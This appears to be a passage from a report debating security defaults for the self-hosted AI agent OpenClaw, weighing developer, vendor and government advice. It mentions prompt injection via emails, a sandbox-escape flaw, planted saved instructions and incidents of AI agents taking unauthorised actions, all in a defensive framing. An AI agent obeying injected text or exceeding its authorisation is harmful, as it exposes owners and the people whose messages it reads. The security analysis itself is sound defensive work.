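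The owner should therefore restore memory only from a backup made before the break-in. If the logs don't show when the break-in began, it is safer to start with an empty memory and reinstall each skill from its source. The owner will then have to tell the assistant their preferences again, such as which dentist they prefer.

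## Who should be responsible for setting the limits?

OpenClaw's developers leave whoever runs the software to set most of the limits. SecurityScorecard and other critics think the developers should ship it with strict settings, and Microsoft has advised that most organisations may do better not to run it. Developers and owners have to share responsibility to some extent, because the developers choose the default settings but only the owner knows which accounts and people matter.

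### The developers' case for trusting the operator

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that each gateway serves either one operator or a team whose members trust one another. The developers set strict defaults, such as pairing for unknown senders, where a stranger might get in, and loose ones where they expect the owner to be in charge. If the machine's owner is giving the commands, asking for approval before each one mostly gets in the way.

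The same assumption explains why an agent running outside the sandbox can, by default, read and search the conversations of every other agent on its gateway, including those with other people. This might surprise a team, but the developers don't treat it as a flaw, because people who need to keep secrets from each other should have separate gateways.

The programmers' refusal to count prompt injection alone as a vulnerability also has a practical justification. The project received 470 advisories in eleven weeks, and the programmers need some way to sort these reports. No patch can make a model resist every injection, so a report that shows only a manipulated model gives them nothing to fix. They accept a report if the injected text gets past a login, a tool rule or the sandbox, because they can fix that.

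OpenClaw's developers have been open about the danger. An earlier version of their security guide called the software "both a product and an experiment", told readers that no setup was perfectly secure, and gave them a strict configuration to copy. An expert who runs the agent on a spare computer with no valuable accounts would gain little from having those limits imposed.

The trust model is weakest when the agent reads an email, because an agent that runs commands without approval then trusts the email's author as well as the owner.

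### The case for shipping it locked down

SecurityScorecard argues that powerful software should start with strict settings because most people keep the defaults. An owner who finds a sandbox inconvenient will look for the setting and probably learn what it does before turning it off. But if the sandbox is off by default, an owner who needs it may never find out that it exists. A default that is too loose could also expose a mailbox, which is worse than the hour that an overly strict one might waste.

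China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, made a similar complaint in March. According to ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), it warned that weak default settings were especially risky when combined with the agent's extensive system permissions, and that finance and energy companies could be among those harmed.

The argument fits some settings better than others. SecurityScorecard applied it to the control panel's network address, but that default was already strict on ordinary installations. Owners who opened their panels anyway needed an easy and safe way to connect a phone. The argument is much stronger for shell commands and the sandbox, because an owner who changes nothing gets an agent that can run any command on the machine.

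Strict defaults can also backfire. Frequent approval requests may lead people to approve everything. A sandbox interrupts them less, but OpenClaw usually builds it with Docker, which a new owner might have to install first. Someone who gets stuck installing Docker may copy instructions from the internet that turn off other protections along with the sandbox.

### Microsoft's advice not to run it

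The best-known advice against using OpenClaw comes from Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), published on 19 February: "For most environments, the appropriate decision may be not to deploy it." The wording is more cautious than a ban, and Microsoft set conditions for organisations that still wanted to evaluate the software:

- Run it on a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer that nobody uses for daily work.
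- Give it accounts created for the purpose, with few rights and no sensitive data.
- Check its saved instructions regularly for rules that nobody meant to add.
- Reinstall it regularly, and rebuild it at once if it behaves strangely.

These conditions would rule out much of what people want from a personal agent. The dental assistant could have its own mailbox and server, but its owner's medical appointments are themselves arguably sensitive data.

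Microsoft agrees with OpenClaw's developers that the operator is responsible for a self-hosted agent. The supplier of a managed assistant controls the software and its updates, but an organisation that runs OpenClaw takes over that work, and Microsoft doubts that most organisations are ready for it. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, the security company Sophos similarly thinks that even organisations with deep experience of AI and security would struggle to configure OpenClaw well enough.

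Microsoft sells many of the security products that its post recommends. It also sells managed assistants, which have had serious flaws too, including EchoLeak in its own Copilot. The post predates many of OpenClaw's fixes, but its main concern still applies because the agent reads strangers' text while holding valid credentials.

A company that forbids OpenClaw needs to offer staff another way to do the work. Otherwise, they may run it on personal accounts, where the company can't set limits.

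### What governments ask for

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agency wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

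The agencies tell organisations to align their controls with *Zero Trust Architecture*, a general security standard that NIST, the US standards institute, wrote before agents of this kind existed. Under zero trust, a system checks each request wherever it comes from. OpenClaw initially did nearly the opposite, trusting connections that appeared to come from its own machine.

The NCSC followed up on 20 August with interim advice, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace the interim advice. For now, the NCSC tells organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework.

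| Guidance | Who may give commands | Network exposure | Accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's zero trust standard | Check every request | Don't trust a connection because of where it comes from | Grant only the access needed, one session at a time |
| The joint guidance of May 2026 | Verify callers, require signed commands, and have people approve high-impact actions | Isolate agents, and add human review where an outgoing connection could do serious harm | Give each agent its own identity, minimal rights and credentials that expire |
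| The NCSC's August advice | Name someone who is responsible for the agent and can intervene | Refuse connections by default where possible | Give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials |

Belgium's advice is narrower because it responds to individual flaws. For a flaw that let attackers escape OpenClaw's sandbox restrictions, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium told users to install release 2026.3.31 with the highest priority, after thorough testing. It gave the same advice about three other serious flaws. The advice is sensible but hard to follow for software that changes so quickly. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counts 106 releases in the 230 days before work on version 2.0 slowed the pace. That is about one every two days, so a company that tested each release thoroughly would almost always have more testing to do.

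Singapore's IMDA told users to be prepared to add guardrails themselves, because OpenClaw had "limited built-in security controls". Microsoft had used the same phrase in February, and IMDA lists Microsoft among the companies whose experience it drew on, so the two judgements aren't fully independent.

None of this advice is binding in itself. The joint guidance makes recommendations, and its disclaimer describes the material as general. CISA can issue binding directives to US federal civilian agencies, but the joint guidance isn't one. CNCERT and the Belgian centre issued warnings. An organisation can still make any of these recommendations compulsory for its own staff or write them into a contract with a supplier.

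In a May blog post reprinted by New Business, the NCSC wrote that people remain accountable for deploying an agent, its access, its safeguards and the consequences. It wants organisations to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems, who approves its access and who can stop it. That works for a company with a security team, but it leaves part of the question open for a household, where one person has all of these jobs and the developers have already made many of the decisions.

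### Where the parties really differ

#### The expected user

The parties have different users in mind. Conscia, an IT services company, quotes a maintainer who warned on the project's Discord that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for people who don't understand how to run a command line. The warning implies that OpenClaw is meant for experts, and loose defaults are defensible for them.

Version 2.0, released on 30 August, makes the software easier for everyone else. Rudolph, the OpenClaw Foundation's community manager, says the project began by simplifying installation and rebuilding the browser app. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, the new installer postpones complicated settings so that people can start talking to the agent sooner. Someone who couldn't have installed OpenClaw in January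 may now be able to, and the project can't reasonably expect them to know which postponed settings matter.

*The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the release also added shared cloud sessions. OpenClaw now has named roles that restrict what each teammate can do, but the developers describe these as an aid to collaboration, not a way to isolate people from one another. A team that relies on the roles for isolation could give a new colleague far more access than it intended.

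#### Lost convenience

The developers accept more risk to keep the agent useful, while the government agencies prioritize containing risk over efficiency. But OpenClaw's earlier guide advised owners to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later, which is close to the phased approach in the joint guidance. By default, however, owners start with unrestricted commands and have to narrow them.

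The developers could follow their own advice by making the strict configuration the default. A new agent would have messaging tools and no shell. The first time a task needed a shell command, the software could explain the risk and offer to turn on the shell inside a sandbox. An owner who only wanted help with appointments might never see this offer, while programmers, who are best able to decide, would see it almost at once.

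#### Whether a warning shifts responsibility

OpenClaw's security policy excludes reports about public internet exposure and uses that the documentation advises against. This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, since the developers can't fix a user's firewall. But it doesn't settle who is to blame when an owner exposes a control panel by following steps that the software made easy.

A warning shifts responsibility more convincingly if people see it before they make the risky choice, understand it, and have a practical alternative. The setting name "dangerouslyAllowNameMatching" meets these conditions fairly well, because an operator has to type the warning to turn the feature on and can use numeric IDs instead. A message on Discord meets them poorly, because many new owners will never read it. The container images fall in between, because the documentation explains that they listen beyond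 loopback, but someone who runs a ready-made configuration file may not have opened the documentation.

Warnings to the owner also don't reach the other people whose information is at risk. The owner's mailbox contains messages from friends, colleagues and the dental clinic, none of whom agreed to let an agent read them. An owner can accept a risk to their own calendar, but has a weaker claim to accept one for everyone who has written to them. This is a good reason for developers to set strict defaults, even for expert users.

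### Would stricter defaults drive users away?

OpenClaw's history in 2026 only partly answers the question, because its developers tightened some settings but did not change the most important ones. When they stopped accepting Telegram usernames, they supplied a command to repair the allowlists, which shows that a project can remove a convenience and help people adapt.

But commands still run on the host without approval by default. ClawBeat reports that version 2.0 includes a new sandbox for untrusted code, which is off by default, and a credential store that doesn't encrypt credentials on disk. The developers also loosened a limit on the settings changes an agent can request. Nobody has yet seen how OpenClaw's users would react to a sandbox that was on by default.

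The available numbers don't measure users well either. Rudolph reports that 933 people contributed to version 2.0, 569 of them for the first time, so the earlier restrictions evidently didn't stop the project from attracting programmers. But programmers are probably the least likely to give up over a difficult setting, and the figure doesn't count people who tried the software and left.

Internet scans can't fill the gap, because an owner who moves a panel to loopback disappears from Censys's count, just as one who uninstalls OpenClaw does. A falling count could therefore mean better security or fewer users.

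The developers could find out by turning the sandbox on for a random half of new installations whose owners agree to share usage data. They would then compare how many people in each group finished the setup, still used the agent a month later, and had switched the sandbox off. If nearly everyone switched it off in the first week, the stricter default would have achieved little. If most people left it on and kept using the agent, convenience would be a much weaker reason to keep the current default.
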